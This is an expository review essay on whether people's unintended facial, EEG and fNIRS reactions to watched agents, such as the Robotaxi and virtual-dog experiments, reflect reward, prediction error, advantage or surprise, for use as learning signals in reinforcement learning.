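# Whether human reactions track reward, surprise or prediction error when watching agents

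## What is recorded, and what it might measure

People who watch a robot or a game-playing program react to it, mostly without meaning to teach it anything. They frown, smile, lean in and shake their heads, and their brains respond within a fraction of a second to whatever they take for a mistake. Researchers in robotics and brain-computer interfaces train models to detect these reactions and pass them to the machine as a learning signal. This is attractive because it takes no extra effort from people, who would have reacted anyway. But the reactions are hard to interpret, because the same frown can mean several different things.

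In one of the interactions that *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) collected outside the laboratory, a coffee-making robot dropped a capsule on the floor, mimed placing it in the machine, closed the clip and brewed a cup of water. The person in front of it reacted again at each step after the drop. People reacted in some way to 97.67% of the robot errors in that dataset, so a program that had to learn from its audience would have many reactions to use.

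Suppose the person frowns as the capsule hits the floor. The frown could mean that a dropped capsule is bad. It could mean that the result was worse than the person expected, in which case someone who had already seen five capsules fall would hardly frown at the sixth. Or it could mean only that something unlikely had happened, in which case the person might also frown when a robot that had failed many times made the coffee correctly. A learning program would need to treat the frown differently in each case, and in the last case the frown would not indicate whether to repeat the action or avoid it.

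The observer is the person watching, and the agent is the robot or program being watched. A reaction is any response of the observer's face, head or brain that is not meant to teach the agent. A task statistic is any number that describes the task, and a decoder is a model trained to estimate a task statistic from recorded reactions.

### The recordings

Video of the face is the cheapest data to collect. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed 17 people as they watched a simulated taxi, Robotaxi, drive around a grid. The taxi gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car, and the observers' pay rose and fell with its score. The team told the observers that their reactions were being recorded for research, but did not mention teaching. From every frame,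 software extracted the pose of the head and the activity of facial action units, the small separate movements that make up an expression. Most reactions fell between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. The early reactions are a hint that expectation plays some part, because an observer can see the taxi approaching a parked car well before it hits.

Facial electromyography uses electrodes on the skin of the face to detect muscle contractions too slight for a camera to pick up. The two muscles that matter most are the corrugator, which draws the brows together, and the zygomaticus, which pulls up the corners of the mouth.

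The electroencephalogram (EEG), recorded by electrodes on the scalp, times brain activity to the millisecond but locates it only roughly. After an event that a person perceives as an error, the EEG shows an error potential (ErrP). *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes it as a negative peak between 80 and 300 milliseconds and a positive peak between 200 and 500. The error can be someone else's, in which case researchers call the negative deflection the observer error-related negativity (oERN). A related response, the feedback-related negativity (FRN), appears over the front of the scalp about a quarter of a second after a person learns how an attempt turned out. One long-standing theory holds that it reflects a signal of whether the outcome was better or worse than expected. These shapes are clear only when many trials are averaged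 (the example that Poole and Lee plot combines 185 from one person), but a decoder in live use has to work from a single trial.

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures blood flow in the brain. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) fitted 25 people with a headband that shines infrared light through the forehead into the prefrontal cortex, and had them watch a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. Movement affects fNIRS less than EEG, but the fNIRS signal lags by 5 to 7 seconds, long enough for several events to occur in Flappy Bird.

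### The quantities

Most of the candidate quantities come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from a score. Reward measures how good one step or event is in itself. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which may involve chance. The value of a situation, written V, is the total future reward expected if the agent keeps following its policy, usually with later rewards counted for somewhat less. Q is the same total when the next action is also specified.

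The advantage of an action is the difference, A = Q − V. It is positive when the action is better than the agent's own average in that situation and negative when it is worse, and it averages zero over all the agent's choices. Optimality is a cruder label, equal to 1 if no other action would have had a higher Q under the best possible policy and 0 otherwise.

Santaniello and colleagues used two labels related to the optimality label. They sorted the agent's behaviour into optimal, suboptimal and worst-case, and they also compared each action with the choices of ten near-optimal policies and averaged the differences. Their decoders achieved an F1 score (which balances false alarms against misses) of 67% when separating optimal from suboptimal behaviour, and 46% when separating all three grades. The labels don't take into account what the observer expected to see, so the scores alone cannot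 show what the blood-flow signal tracked.

A prediction error is what happened minus what somebody expected. Diederen and Fletcher (2020), in *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, give the example of a person who expects £10 and receives £16. The error is £6, and a learner who corrects by half of each error will expect £13 next time. The signed prediction error is positive when the outcome is better than expected and negative when it is worse. The unsigned prediction error, which some authors call a salience error, measures only the size of the difference, so receiving £4 instead of £10 would count as much as receiving £16. In a task with many steps, the calculation also includes expected future reward. The usual formula, the temporal-difference error, adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the new situation and subtracts the value of the old one. By this definition,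 a taxi that turns towards a passenger produces a positive error several squares before it earns anything.

Surprise is harder to define. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) lists 18 mathematical definitions. The simplest, Shannon surprise, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to the event beforehand. With base 2 logarithms, it is measured in bits, so a certain event has 0 bits of surprise and the result of a fair coin toss has 1. Shannon surprise doesn't depend on whether the event was welcome or how much was at stake.

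Papers don't all use "surprise" in the same sense, though. *Surprise Acts as a Reducer of Outcome Value in Human Reinforcement Learning* uses it for the size of the prediction error. Cui and colleagues, listing statistics that a decoder might predict, model surprise as an action's Q under the agent's own policy minus its Q under the best policy. That difference measures how much value the agent's later play will probably lose, and it doesn't involve any probability assigned by an observer. Two papers that both find a response to "surprise" may therefore have found responses to different things.

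V and Q depend on the agent and its task and can be computed given enough time, whereas the observer's expectation is a belief that can be wrong. For example, a newcomer may give an agent one chance in ten when it actually succeeds nine times in ten. Cui and colleagues allow for this in their formal model, where a reaction depends on how the observer currently understands the task and the agent's policy. Their experiment also manipulated expectations. Before each Robotaxi episode, observers chose a vehicle. The choice changed only its appearance, so observers who believed they had picked a good one had hopes with no basis in the true values. The team also gave the taxi a 10% chance of choosing its plan again at every step, because they guessed that violating observers' expectations would draw more reactions.

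The value of a reward also depends on the person receiving it. Diederen and Fletcher point out that hunger makes even a bland meal more valuable, and that people differ in how much they like a gamble. The experimenters tied the observers' pay to the taxi's score to make them want what the score rewarded.

### One attempt, four cases

For example, an observer might watch a robot try once to grasp an object. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Before the attempt, the observer assigns success a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, so their expected reward is also 0.9 or 0.1.

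| Event | Observer's probability of success | Reward | Signed error | Unsigned error | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected success | 0.9 | 1 | +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Unexpected success | 0.1 | 1 | +0.9 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Expected failure | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Unexpected failure | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 3.3 |

If reactions track reward, they should be similar for the two successes. If they track signed prediction error, they should be nearly the same for an expected success and an expected failure, whose errors differ by only 0.2, even though only the success was rewarded. If they track surprise, they should be similar for the unexpected success and the unexpected failure.

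An observer who confidently expects the agent to succeed produces only the top and bottom rows. Between those rows, signed error falls as reward falls, while unsigned error and surprise rise. A decoder trained on this observer's reactions could therefore score equally well by tracking any of the four. The four no longer change together in this way for a pessimistic observer, who is surprised by success, so a decoder that relied on surprise would report the agent's successes as failures.

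The last two columns always rise and fall together, whatever the probabilities. When the rewards are 1 and 0, the unsigned error equals 1 minus the probability that the observer gave to the actual outcome, and surprise is −log₂(1 − unsigned error). Modirshanechi and colleagues call two measures indistinguishable when one is a strictly increasing function of the other, since anything that the first explains, the second explains too. An experimenter who fits straight lines to data from a win-or-lose task might still find that surprise fits the voltages better than unsigned error does, but this would only show that the relation between voltage and probability is closer to logarithmic than to linear.

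Changing the stakes separates surprise from unsigned prediction error. If a fair coin toss is worth 1 point or nothing, either result carries 1 bit of surprise and an unsigned error of 0.5 points. Raising the prize to 20 points leaves the surprise at 1 bit but increases the error to 10 points.

### Good actions and good outcomes

Everything in the table concerns what happened. A learning program mostly needs to know whether the agent acted well, which is a separate matter. Pan and Schökopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, begin with two people who each choose numbers for a lottery. One wins a million dollars, though the two choices were equally good. They go on to prove that the total reward from any run splits exactly into three pieces: the value of the starting point, the advantages of the agent's actions, and a remainder due to chance moves by the environment. For a single decision this comes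 down to

outcome − V = (Q − V) + (outcome − Q).

The left side is the total error. The first bracket is the action part, which is the advantage, and the second is the outcome part.

Suppose the robot has two grasps and uses them equally often. The firm one has a Q of 0.9 and the clumsy one 0.3, so V is 0.6. The robot chooses the firm grasp but drops the object. The total error is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, which is the sum of +0.3 for choosing the better grasp and −0.9 for the bad outcome. If the robot had chosen the clumsy grasp and dropped the object, the total would also have been −0.6, but with −0.3 for the action and −0.3 for the outcome. A success with either grasp gives a total error of +0.4.

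So the total error depends only on the result. On a single attempt, even a decoder that recovered it perfectly would give the same penalty to a firm grasp that failed through bad luck as to a clumsy grasp that failed because it was clumsy. Over many attempts, the luck averages out. The firm grasp succeeds nine times in ten, so its average error is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.6 = +0.3, which equals its advantage. The same calculation gives −0.3 for the clumsy grasp. A reaction that encoded the total signed error would therefore be a noisy but unbiased estimate of the advantage, provided that the observer's expectation stayed at 0.6 until the result came in.

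The observer's expectation may well change before the result. An observer who can tell a firm grasp from a clumsy one will revise it as soon as the hand closes, and will expect 0.9 from the firm grasp before anything is lifted. The action part then occurs at the choice and the outcome part at the result. Reactions to the result alone would average zero for both grasps, so a decoder that used only those reactions would learn nothing about which grasp to prefer. If the observer cannot tell the grasps apart, there is no action part, and the whole −0.6 occurs at the result. EEG can separate the two moments if they are a second apart. A blood-flow signal with a lag of several seconds, which Santaniello and colleagues cut into windows of 5 to 7 seconds, will tend to mix them.

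Unlike optimality, the advantage also depends on how often the agent chooses each action. If the robot learns to use the firm grasp nine times in ten, V rises to 0.84 and the advantage of the firm grasp falls from +0.3 to +0.06, although the grasp works as well as before and its optimality label is still 1.

### What an experiment has to vary

Separating reward from surprise and prediction error requires showing the same outcome to observers who expected different things. *An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error*, an experiment that recorded the brain's magnetic fields, describes the pattern a signed error must show. The experiment pairs wins and losses with probabilities of .25, .50 and .75. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the signed error for a win falls from +0.75 to +0.25 as the win becomes more likely, while the error for a loss rises from −0.75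 to −0.25 as the loss becomes more likely. The two lines slope in opposite directions and would meet at zero if the outcome were certain. A signal that tracked reward would give two flat lines, and one that tracked surprise would give two lines that fall together from 2 bits to about 0.4.

Many studies instead fit a learning model to the task, compute a prediction error for every trial and test whether it correlates with the recorded signal. *Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning* gives reasons for preferring the pattern test, which assumes only that the signal consistently rises or falls as the error increases. Where neural signals do follow signed error, the relation is far from linear. Different learning models can also produce error estimates that differ in size but correlate so closely that a good fit to one is hard to interpret.

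To distinguish unsigned error from surprise, an experiment needs to vary the size of the stakes and include trials with no stakes. In *Feedback-Related Negativity and Frontal Midline Theta Reflect Dissociable Processing of Reinforcement*, Rawls, Miskovic and colleagues (2020) had people press a button quickly to gain points, to avoid losing points, or with no points at stake. When there were stakes, they were 5, 10 or 20 points. The researchers reasoned that an unlikely result with no points at stake is still surprising but produces no reward prediction error. They included the loss-avoidance trials because a signal that responds to salience should respond to potential losses as well as potential gains.

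A good action can be distinguished from a good outcome only when chance affects the outcome. If every action always leads to the same outcome, the luck term in Pan and Schölkopf's formula is zero, and the total error equals the advantage.

The candidates can also coincide by accident, and they nearly do in Robotaxi. After each pickup, the taxi chose one of three targets with equal probability: passengers, roadblocks or parked cars. Their rewards are +6, −1 and −5, which average to zero. An observer who had learned this pattern would expect about 0 from the next pickup, so the signed prediction error would equal the reward. But the observer may have expected something different just before impact, with the target in plain view, and the reward labels do not record that expectation.

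The most common obstacle is a task that is too easy. Engineers like to demonstrate agents that mostly work, so errors are rare, and rare events evoke a brain response whether or not they are errors. Psychologists have long produced the P3, a large positive wave about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus, by inserting an occasional odd item into a run of ordinary ones. By Poole and Lee's timings, the P3 falls inside the window of the positive peak of the error potential. If the agent errs one time in ten and the observer knows it, each error carries 3.3 bits of surprise and each success 0.15, which correspond to the top and bottom rows of the table. A classifier that seems to detect errors in such recordings may therefore be detecting rare events.

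Moderate difficulty reduces the problem without removing it. Rawls and colleagues adjusted the time limit so that people succeeded on 66% of trials, but failure was still less common and therefore more surprising, at about 1.6 bits compared with 0.6 for success. The passive condition of *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) goes further by making the agent mix optimal and suboptimal actions in roughly equal parts. An observer who noticed the mix would find good and bad actions equally surprising, so rarity could not explain a difference in the response. Reward and signed prediction error, however, would still match on every trial.

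Showing successes and failures equally often also does not make observers expect them equally. Rawls and colleagues concede that expectations probably shift from trial to trial in ways that overall frequencies do not capture. In the passive task of Santaniello and colleagues, an agent that began to fail went on failing until the episode ended. The tenth bad action in a row has the same label as the first, but by then an attentive observer presumably expects it. The two middle rows of the table, unlikely success and likely failure, come only from an agent that observers expect to fail.

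## The view that reactions report how good the outcome was

The simplest view is that people frown at bad outcomes and smile or nod at good ones. If that is right, a decoder trained on these reactions should estimate reward, whatever the observer expected.

This view is a reasonable starting point. An observer with money at stake wants the agent to do well, and that should show at least a little in their face. When pay depends on the agent's score, as it did in Robotaxi, the score the computer logs roughly matches what the observer wants.

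Reward is also the easiest quantity to label. If the log records that a taxi hit a parked car and lost 5 points, the experimenter can label that moment without any other information. To label it with an advantage, the experimenter would have to estimate the value of each situation under a particular policy. A prediction error would require knowing what the observer believed just beforehand, which logs don't contain.

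A program that knew what each kind of event was worth could also plan its own behaviour, including behaviour the observer had never seen. Rewards stay the same while the program learns. A passenger is worth 6 points however well the taxi performs, whereas the advantage of the firm grasp in the earlier example fell from +0.3 to +0.06 as the robot came to prefer it.

### Smiles as approval

Early systems mostly assumed that facial expressions show approval. Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016), in *Face valuing*, treated a user's visible satisfaction as a value function, an estimate of the reward still to come, and trained it with temporal-difference methods. Their agent needed far fewer rewards given by hand than one without access to the face. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this evidence came from one well-trained user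 in a grip-selection task. Cui and colleagues describe two similar systems. One used a fixed rule to convert the output of an existing emotion classifier into feedback, and the other steered an agent towards behaviour that a model predicted would make people smile.

Li and colleagues collected much more data, from 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam. The visitors trained a program to play a version of Super Mario Bros by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval, while a camera filmed their faces. The team told some visitors that happy and sad expressions would also count as reward, but only the key presses reached the program. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard with the scores of the relatives or friends training alongside them.

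The team then trained a network on the 498 usable recordings to guess from the face which key the visitor had pressed. In a short version of the paper, Li and colleagues (2021) report accuracies of 66% for visitors with neither the instruction nor the leaderboard, 70% with the instruction, 73% with the leaderboard and 78% with both. Random guessing was about 50% accurate. The 66% is the most relevant figure here because nobody had asked those visitors to use their faces. The instruction made people exaggerate, so the higher figures partly reflect posing.

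Even the 66% figure doesn't show that faces reflect how good the outcome was, because the label was the visitor's judgment of what the program had just done, and that judgment can depend on what the visitor expected. The figure is also low for practical use. In simulations, programs that learned from the guessed key presses did only a little better than programs that learned from random feedback, except in the 78% condition, where the score reached about 10. The true key presses, reduced to plus or minus, gave about 20.

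### The taxi experiment

Cui and colleagues wanted to learn from people who were not trying to teach, which they believed nobody had attempted before. In the first stage of their framework, EMPATHIC, observers with a stake in a known task watch an agent, and a network learns to predict a task statistic from their reactions. In the second, the trained network estimates that statistic from the reactions of people watching an agent whose rewards it doesn't know. The network doesn't receive the task's state or the agent's action, so in principle it can work on a different task. The team tried this with a can-sorting robot, as well as with Robotaxi itself.

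The 17 observers had a financial stake in how the taxi performed. Each started with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease a taxi in each of three sessions. The leases used up the $12, so anything left after the taxi sessions came from the taxi, with each point worth a dollar. Observers also drove the taxi in a practice session before watching, so they knew what the objects on the map did. The observers' average age was 20, and most were computer science students.

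The map was an eight-by-eight grid with two passengers, two roadblocks and two parked cars at the start. When the taxi drove onto an object, the object disappeared, and another of the same type appeared elsewhere two steps later. An episode lasted 200 steps. The taxi nearly always took the shortest path to whichever type of object it was heading for.

Before relying on a network, the six researchers tried to rank the three types of object from best to worst themselves. Each watched one shortened episode from each observer alongside the video of the observer's face, with coloured squares in place of the passengers, roadblocks and cars. The taxi pursued all three types equally often, so its behaviour gave them very little help in ranking the colours.

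The team scored the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for chance and −1 for a reversed ranking. The average was a weak 0.209 (p = 0.078). One researcher averaged 0.569 (p = 0.004), which remained significant after correction for the number of people tested. The others ranged from −0.176 to 0.294. Faces evidently contained some information about the rewards, but most of the people who had designed the experiment could not reliably infer the rewards from them.

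Two of the researchers, who could not see the game, then marked seven gestures in the videos: smiles, pouts, raised eyebrows, frowns, nods, head shakes and eye-rolls. Frowns tended to follow losses and nods tended to follow gains, most often about 1.5 seconds after the event. Smiles were among the most common gestures but were not strongly associated with either gains or losses. Cui and colleagues note that this contradicts the assumption behind the earlier systems, although it could be specific to their setting. A person may smile from amusement or frustration, and a taxi hitting a parked car could prompt either.

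### From faces to a ranking

The decoder used facial action units and head poses as features, rather than raw video. The team detected nods and shakes with a frequency analysis of recent head movements, and merged runs of consecutive frames by keeping the highest value of each feature. They selected the input window by a random search over settings. The options included windows with time before the event, but the selected window was 13 merged frames starting at the event. The head-movement features were computed over the previous 50 frames, so the input still included a little earlier head movement.

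The network was small. It encoded the face and the head separately, combined the two codes and passed them through four hidden layers to give three probabilities, one each for +6, −1 and −5. The quantity it minimised during training was

three-way error + 2 × gain-or-loss error + annotation error.

The first term penalised the model for choosing the wrong reward. The second counted both kinds of loss as one class, so it penalised mistaking a gain for a loss much more than mistaking one loss for another. The third trained the model to reproduce the hand-marked gestures as a side task, which helps when data are scarce. An attempt to train a network directly on the video, without the ready-made features, failed.

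The team used Bayes' rule to get from single events to a ranking. There are six ways to assign the three rewards to the three types of object. Suppose the taxi hits a blue square and the network gives 50% to +6, 30% to −1 and 20% to −5. The probability of each assignment is multiplied by the network's probability for the reward it gives blue, so the two assignments in which blue is worth +6 become more likely relative to the other four. After a whole episode, the team picks the assignment with the highest probability.

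The team kept one of each observer's three episodes out of training. On these held-out episodes, the rankings beat chance with p = 0.0024, or p = 0.0207 when the network trained without the gesture annotations. These p-values don't measure how far the rankings beat chance, and since the network had trained on other episodes from the same 17 people, they don't show that it would work on strangers. The network mostly did poorly on the same observers as the human judges did, which suggests that some observers' faces showed little.

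If reactions do reflect reward, they seem to reflect its sign much better than its size, and it is not clear that the faces revealed its size at all. With three objects, tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by three. A judge who always recognises the passenger but guesses between the roadblock and the car would score 1 half the time and 1/3 the other half, averaging 0.67, which is higher than the best researcher's 0.569. In the annotated videos, the patterns of gestures around −1 events and −5 events were strikingly similar. When the team started the inference from various mistaken beliefs, the hardest to correct was a strong belief that swapped the two losses.

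### The online test

In the most practical test, the taxi learned during the episode. It updated the probabilities of the six assignments from a new observer's live reactions and drove as if the most probable one were true. Because of the pandemic, the team ran this test with 10 friends in their own homes. They did not pay these observers or give them a practice drive, and they suspected that both omissions made the results worse.

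Nine of the ten sessions ended with a better score than a random policy would have earned, and in seven the most probable assignment was one that leads to the best behaviour. Only three sessions ended with much certainty on assignments that put passengers first. These results are encouraging for a decoder that had never seen these faces, though ten friends with one session each is a small sample.

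The test also poses a problem for a strict version of the reward view, because the observers had no money at stake. They may have cared about the score anyway, as people do when they watch a game, or they may have been reacting to something other than the payoff, and the results fit either explanation.

### The statistics that the network could not learn

Reward was not the only statistic that the team tried. In an appendix, Cui and colleagues report training models on six others. They used an asterisk for the best possible policy and π<sub>b</sub> for the policy that the taxi actually followed:

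| Statistic | Definition |
|---|---|
| Q under the best policy | Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + V\*(s′) |
| Optimality | 1 if the action has the highest Q\*, otherwise 0 |
| Q under the taxi's policy | Q<sup>π<sub>b</sub></sup>(s, a) = R(s, a) + V<sup>π<sub>b</sub></sup>(s′) |
| Advantage under the best policy | A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) |
| Advantage under the taxi's policy | A<sup>π<sub>b</sub></sup>(s, a) = Q<sup>π<sub>b</sub></sup>(s, a) − V<sup>π<sub>b</sub></sup>(s) |
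| "Surprise" | S(s, a) = Q<sup>π<sub>b</sub></sup>(s, a) − Q\*(s, a) |

Here s is the situation, a is the action and s′ is the situation that follows. The formulas leave out the discount on later rewards, which the team applied. The third row also differs from the paper, where the formula ends in V\*(s′). That ending is almost certainly a misprint, because it would make the two Qs identical and the surprise zero at every step.

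None of the six models did better than a constant guess at the average label, and each model's error on other data rose as soon as it began to fit its training data. The comparison between reward and the alternatives was far from even, so these results don't show that reactions track only reward.

The team's explanation is that neighbouring steps have nearly identical inputs, because their windows of video overlap heavily, but can have very different labels. The step on which the taxi hits a car might have an advantage of around −5, and the next step an advantage near zero. A network cannot learn to give such different outputs for practically the same input. The reward model did not have this problem because the team trained it only on events with a non-zero reward, and uneventful steps usually separate those events.

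Training the other models on the same few events would have been fairer but would have revealed little. At the moment of a crash or a pickup, the advantage under the taxi's own policy is likely to rise and fall with the reward, so success with either label would look much the same. The two quantities differ on steps with no reward, such as a turn towards a passenger, but the network could not learn the labels for those steps.

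The values were also approximate. The full set of situations was too large to handle, so the team planned on a frozen map, where objects neither vanish nor reappear, and estimated values by simulating the taxi's future. They also treated each 200-step episode as if it went on forever. A decoder could fail to predict these labels even if facial reactions closely followed the true values.

The result for "surprise" is even less informative. The reward for the current step appears in both Qs and cancels, which leaves the difference between V<sup>π<sub>b</sub></sup>(s′) and V\*(s′). A taxi that has just collected a passenger and one that has just hit a car would therefore get the same surprise score if their next states had the same two values. The formula also leaves out the observer's expectations, so its failure isn't evidence about whether people react to events they find improbable.

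The advantage under the best policy can never be positive, because no action beats the best one. A pickup on the best route and an ordinary step along it both score 0. If people nod at pickups and sit still otherwise, a model trained on these labels has to give a nod and a blank face the same score.

### Why Robotaxi cannot separate the views

Signed prediction error equals reward for an observer who has learned that the taxi chooses its targets at random, but other observers would have different expectations. The table below gives the candidate quantities for three kinds of observer.

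| What the observer believes just before the event | Quantity | Passenger (+6) | Roadblock (−1) | Parked car (−5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three are equally likely | Signed error | +6 | −1 | −5 |
| | Unsigned error | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| | Surprise (bits) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| The taxi is good: 80% passenger, 10% each for the others | Signed error | +1.8 | −5.2 | −9.2 |
| | Unsigned error | 1.8 | 5.2 | 9.2 |
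| | Surprise (bits) | 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| The taxi is one step from its target and will probably reach it | Signed error | +0.4 | −0.07 | −0.33 |
| | Unsigned error | 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| | Surprise (bits) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

An observer who thinks all three events equally likely is equally surprised by each, so a decoder that relied on surprise could not beat chance. The ranking result therefore excludes surprise, but only for this observer, and it excludes no other candidate. Unsigned error remains possible but unpromising. A decoder could recognise roadblocks by the weak reactions to them, but it would also have to distinguish an error of 6 from an error of 5. If it confused those two, it would reverse the whole ranking, because the roadblock ranks in the middle.

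The hopeful observer is a more serious problem for the reward view. People who had just chosen and paid to lease a taxi may well have expected it to collect passengers, at least until they had watched it for a while. If an observer expects more than 2.5 points from the next event, unsigned error rises as reward falls, so a decoder could recover the full ranking from the strength of the reaction alone. Surprise separates passengers from the two kinds of crash but not the crashes from each other, which is close to the pattern in the annotated videos.

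Nods tended to follow pickups, which counts against a pure surprise account. If people reacted only to surprise, an observer who expected good outcomes would have no reason to respond to a pickup. So at least one gesture seems to depend on whether the event was good. However, a decoder uses any cue that improves its score, so it could combine nods at good events with startled faces at unexpected ones.

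The last observer in the table can see where the taxi is going. At each step, the taxi had a 10% chance of choosing its target again, and one time in three it would choose the same target, so it stayed on course with a probability of about 93%. If a change of course would earn nothing on that step, the signed error at impact is only a fifteenth of the reward. Most of the error occurred earlier, when the observer realised that the taxi was heading for a parked car. The frown should therefore come mostly during the approach if people react to signed error, but with the crash if they react to reward.

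The timing of the reactions gives some support to the view that they track reward. Frowns and nods most often began after the event, and the decoder worked best with a window that started at the event, even though the search included earlier starts. But neither fact is decisive, because a slow reaction to the taxi's last turn would also appear after the crash, and with so few recordings, a longer window may have done worse only because it gave the network more inputs to overfit.

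The recordings could allow a more precise test by comparing two kinds of collision. Sometimes the taxi drives straight at a parked car for several steps, and sometimes it is heading for a passenger when it suddenly swerves into a car beside it. The reward is −5 in both cases, so reactions should be equally strong if they track reward, but stronger for the swerve if they track signed error or surprise. Comparing swerves into cars with swerves into passengers could then help distinguish signed error from surprise. However, the recordings may contain too few sudden swerves to give a clear answer.

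In their model, the team assumed that recent and anticipated events influence reactions but that changes in what people expect of the agent do not. They acknowledged that such changes could affect reactions significantly, and suggested modelling people's expectations explicitly.

### After EMPATHIC

*REACT* (2024) contributed two datasets of people's reactions to robots and their deliberate ratings of the robots, and found preliminary evidence that the history of the interaction matters when interpreting a reaction. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a reaction depends only on the reward of the latest event. But it doesn't support one rival explanation over another, since history could change a person's expectations, their mood or how tired they were of the robot.

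Some researchers have also stopped relying on reactions alone. Kate Candon, a robotics researcher at Yale, told AIhub (*Interview with Kate Candon*, 2025) that she began her doctorate wanting to learn only from implicit feedback, partly because she liked the EMPATHIC work. She told Robohub that her first study recorded people's faces during an online game with a robot and tried to make predictions from their expressions, gaze and head orientation.

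*Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses people's actions as implicit feedback. A person and a robot make a pizza together, and the robot treats each of the person's actions as a choice among alternatives, on the assumption that people usually choose what they prefer. Combining these choices with button presses improved the robot's estimates of people's preferences in simulation, and tests with real users showed a similar trend. Such choices are much less ambiguous than a frown, because someone who reaches for the mushrooms probably wants mushrooms, whether or not the robot has just surprised them.

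## The view that reactions report better or worse than expected

When a taxi hits a roadblock and loses 1 point, an observer who feared it would hit a parked car may feel relieved, while one who hoped it would pick up a passenger may wince. If reactions depend on how an event compares with what the observer expected, the reward alone won't predict them.

Researchers have proposed two versions of this view, one about actions and one about results. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, argue that people who train an agent judge each action against the agent's current behaviour, which makes their feedback resemble the advantage. The neuroscientists Holroyd and Coles (2002) proposed that the FRN reflects a signed prediction error, the difference between the result and what the person expected. If a robot chooses its best grasp and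 the object slips anyway, someone judging the action should approve, but someone judging the result should be disappointed.

### When the two versions agree

The two versions agree on average if the observer's expectation is accurate. In symbols, the temporal-difference error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward just received and γ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose the agent takes the same action a in the same situation s many times. The average of r + γV(s′) over those attempts is Q(s, a), by the definition of Q, and V(s) is the same every time. The average error is therefore Q(s, a) − V(s), which is the advantage. The firm grasp in the earlier example had an average error of +0.3 for this reason.

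An observer may expect something other than V. If someone gives the grasping robot only a 0.1 chance of success, their prediction errors average 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8 for the firm grasp and 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2 for the clumsy one. On average, both grasps pleasantly surprise this observer, even though the clumsy one is worse than the robot's usual performance. But the average errors still differ by 0.6, as they would for an accurate observer.

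Misjudging where an action leads does more harm. An observer who mistakes a dead end for a shortcut will be pleased when the taxi turns into it and disappointed a few steps later. The reaction at the turn would then favour the wrong action.

### The virtual dog

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people's feedback depends on how the agent behaved before. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square on a grid as fast as possible without crossing green squares. After every step, people gave feedback on a slider with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The researchers scored this feedback from −50 to 50, with 0 for doing nothing.

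The team told each person that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples of each. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs avoided them by a detour, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. In the first two walks the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the detour. The researchers then compared the feedback on the first step of this third walk, when all the dogs did the same thing in the same place.

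| Dog's first two walks | Predicted advantage of the final step | Surprise | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Positive | High | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | About zero | Low | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Negative | High | −10.8 | −18 |

People with bad dogs tended to reward the step, while the other two groups tended to punish it. The bad-dog group differed significantly from each of the others (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from each other. If feedback followed reward, all three groups should have given about the same feedback. If it followed surprise, the people with bad dogs and the people with good dogs should have responded alike, since both saw a change.

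The middle row fits the advantage less well. A dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of zero, yet people punished it, on average slightly more than they punished the good dog that got worse. They may have been comparing the dog with the behaviour they wanted as well as with its past, or they may have lost patience with a dog that had ignored two rounds of feedback. So the experiment shows that people's standard depends on the agent's earlier behaviour, but not that it equals the agent's average. Feedback also varied a lot between people. The mean in the bad-dog group was well below the median, which suggests that some people punished the improvement quite heavily.

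The experiment can't separate the two versions of the view either, because chance didn't affect where the dog ended up, so a good step always had a good result.

### Three patterns in teaching

MacGlashan and colleagues describe three useful ways of giving feedback, relate them to well-studied methods of training behaviour, and show that the advantage reproduces all three. The grasping robot can illustrate this if we add a middling grasp with a Q of 0.6 to the clumsy one at 0.3 and the firm one at 0.9.

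Suppose the robot nearly always uses the clumsy grasp, so V is about 0.3. The middling grasp then has an advantage of +0.3, and the firm one +0.6. A teacher who follows the advantage gives more praise for the bigger improvement, which the team calls differential feedback. Once the robot nearly always uses the firm grasp, V is about 0.9 and the firm grasp's advantage is close to zero. The teacher gradually stops praising it, a pattern called diminishing returns. The middling grasp now has an advantage of −0.3, so the teacher punishes an action that earned praise earlier. This is policy shaping, and it resembles the treatment of the dog that took the detour.

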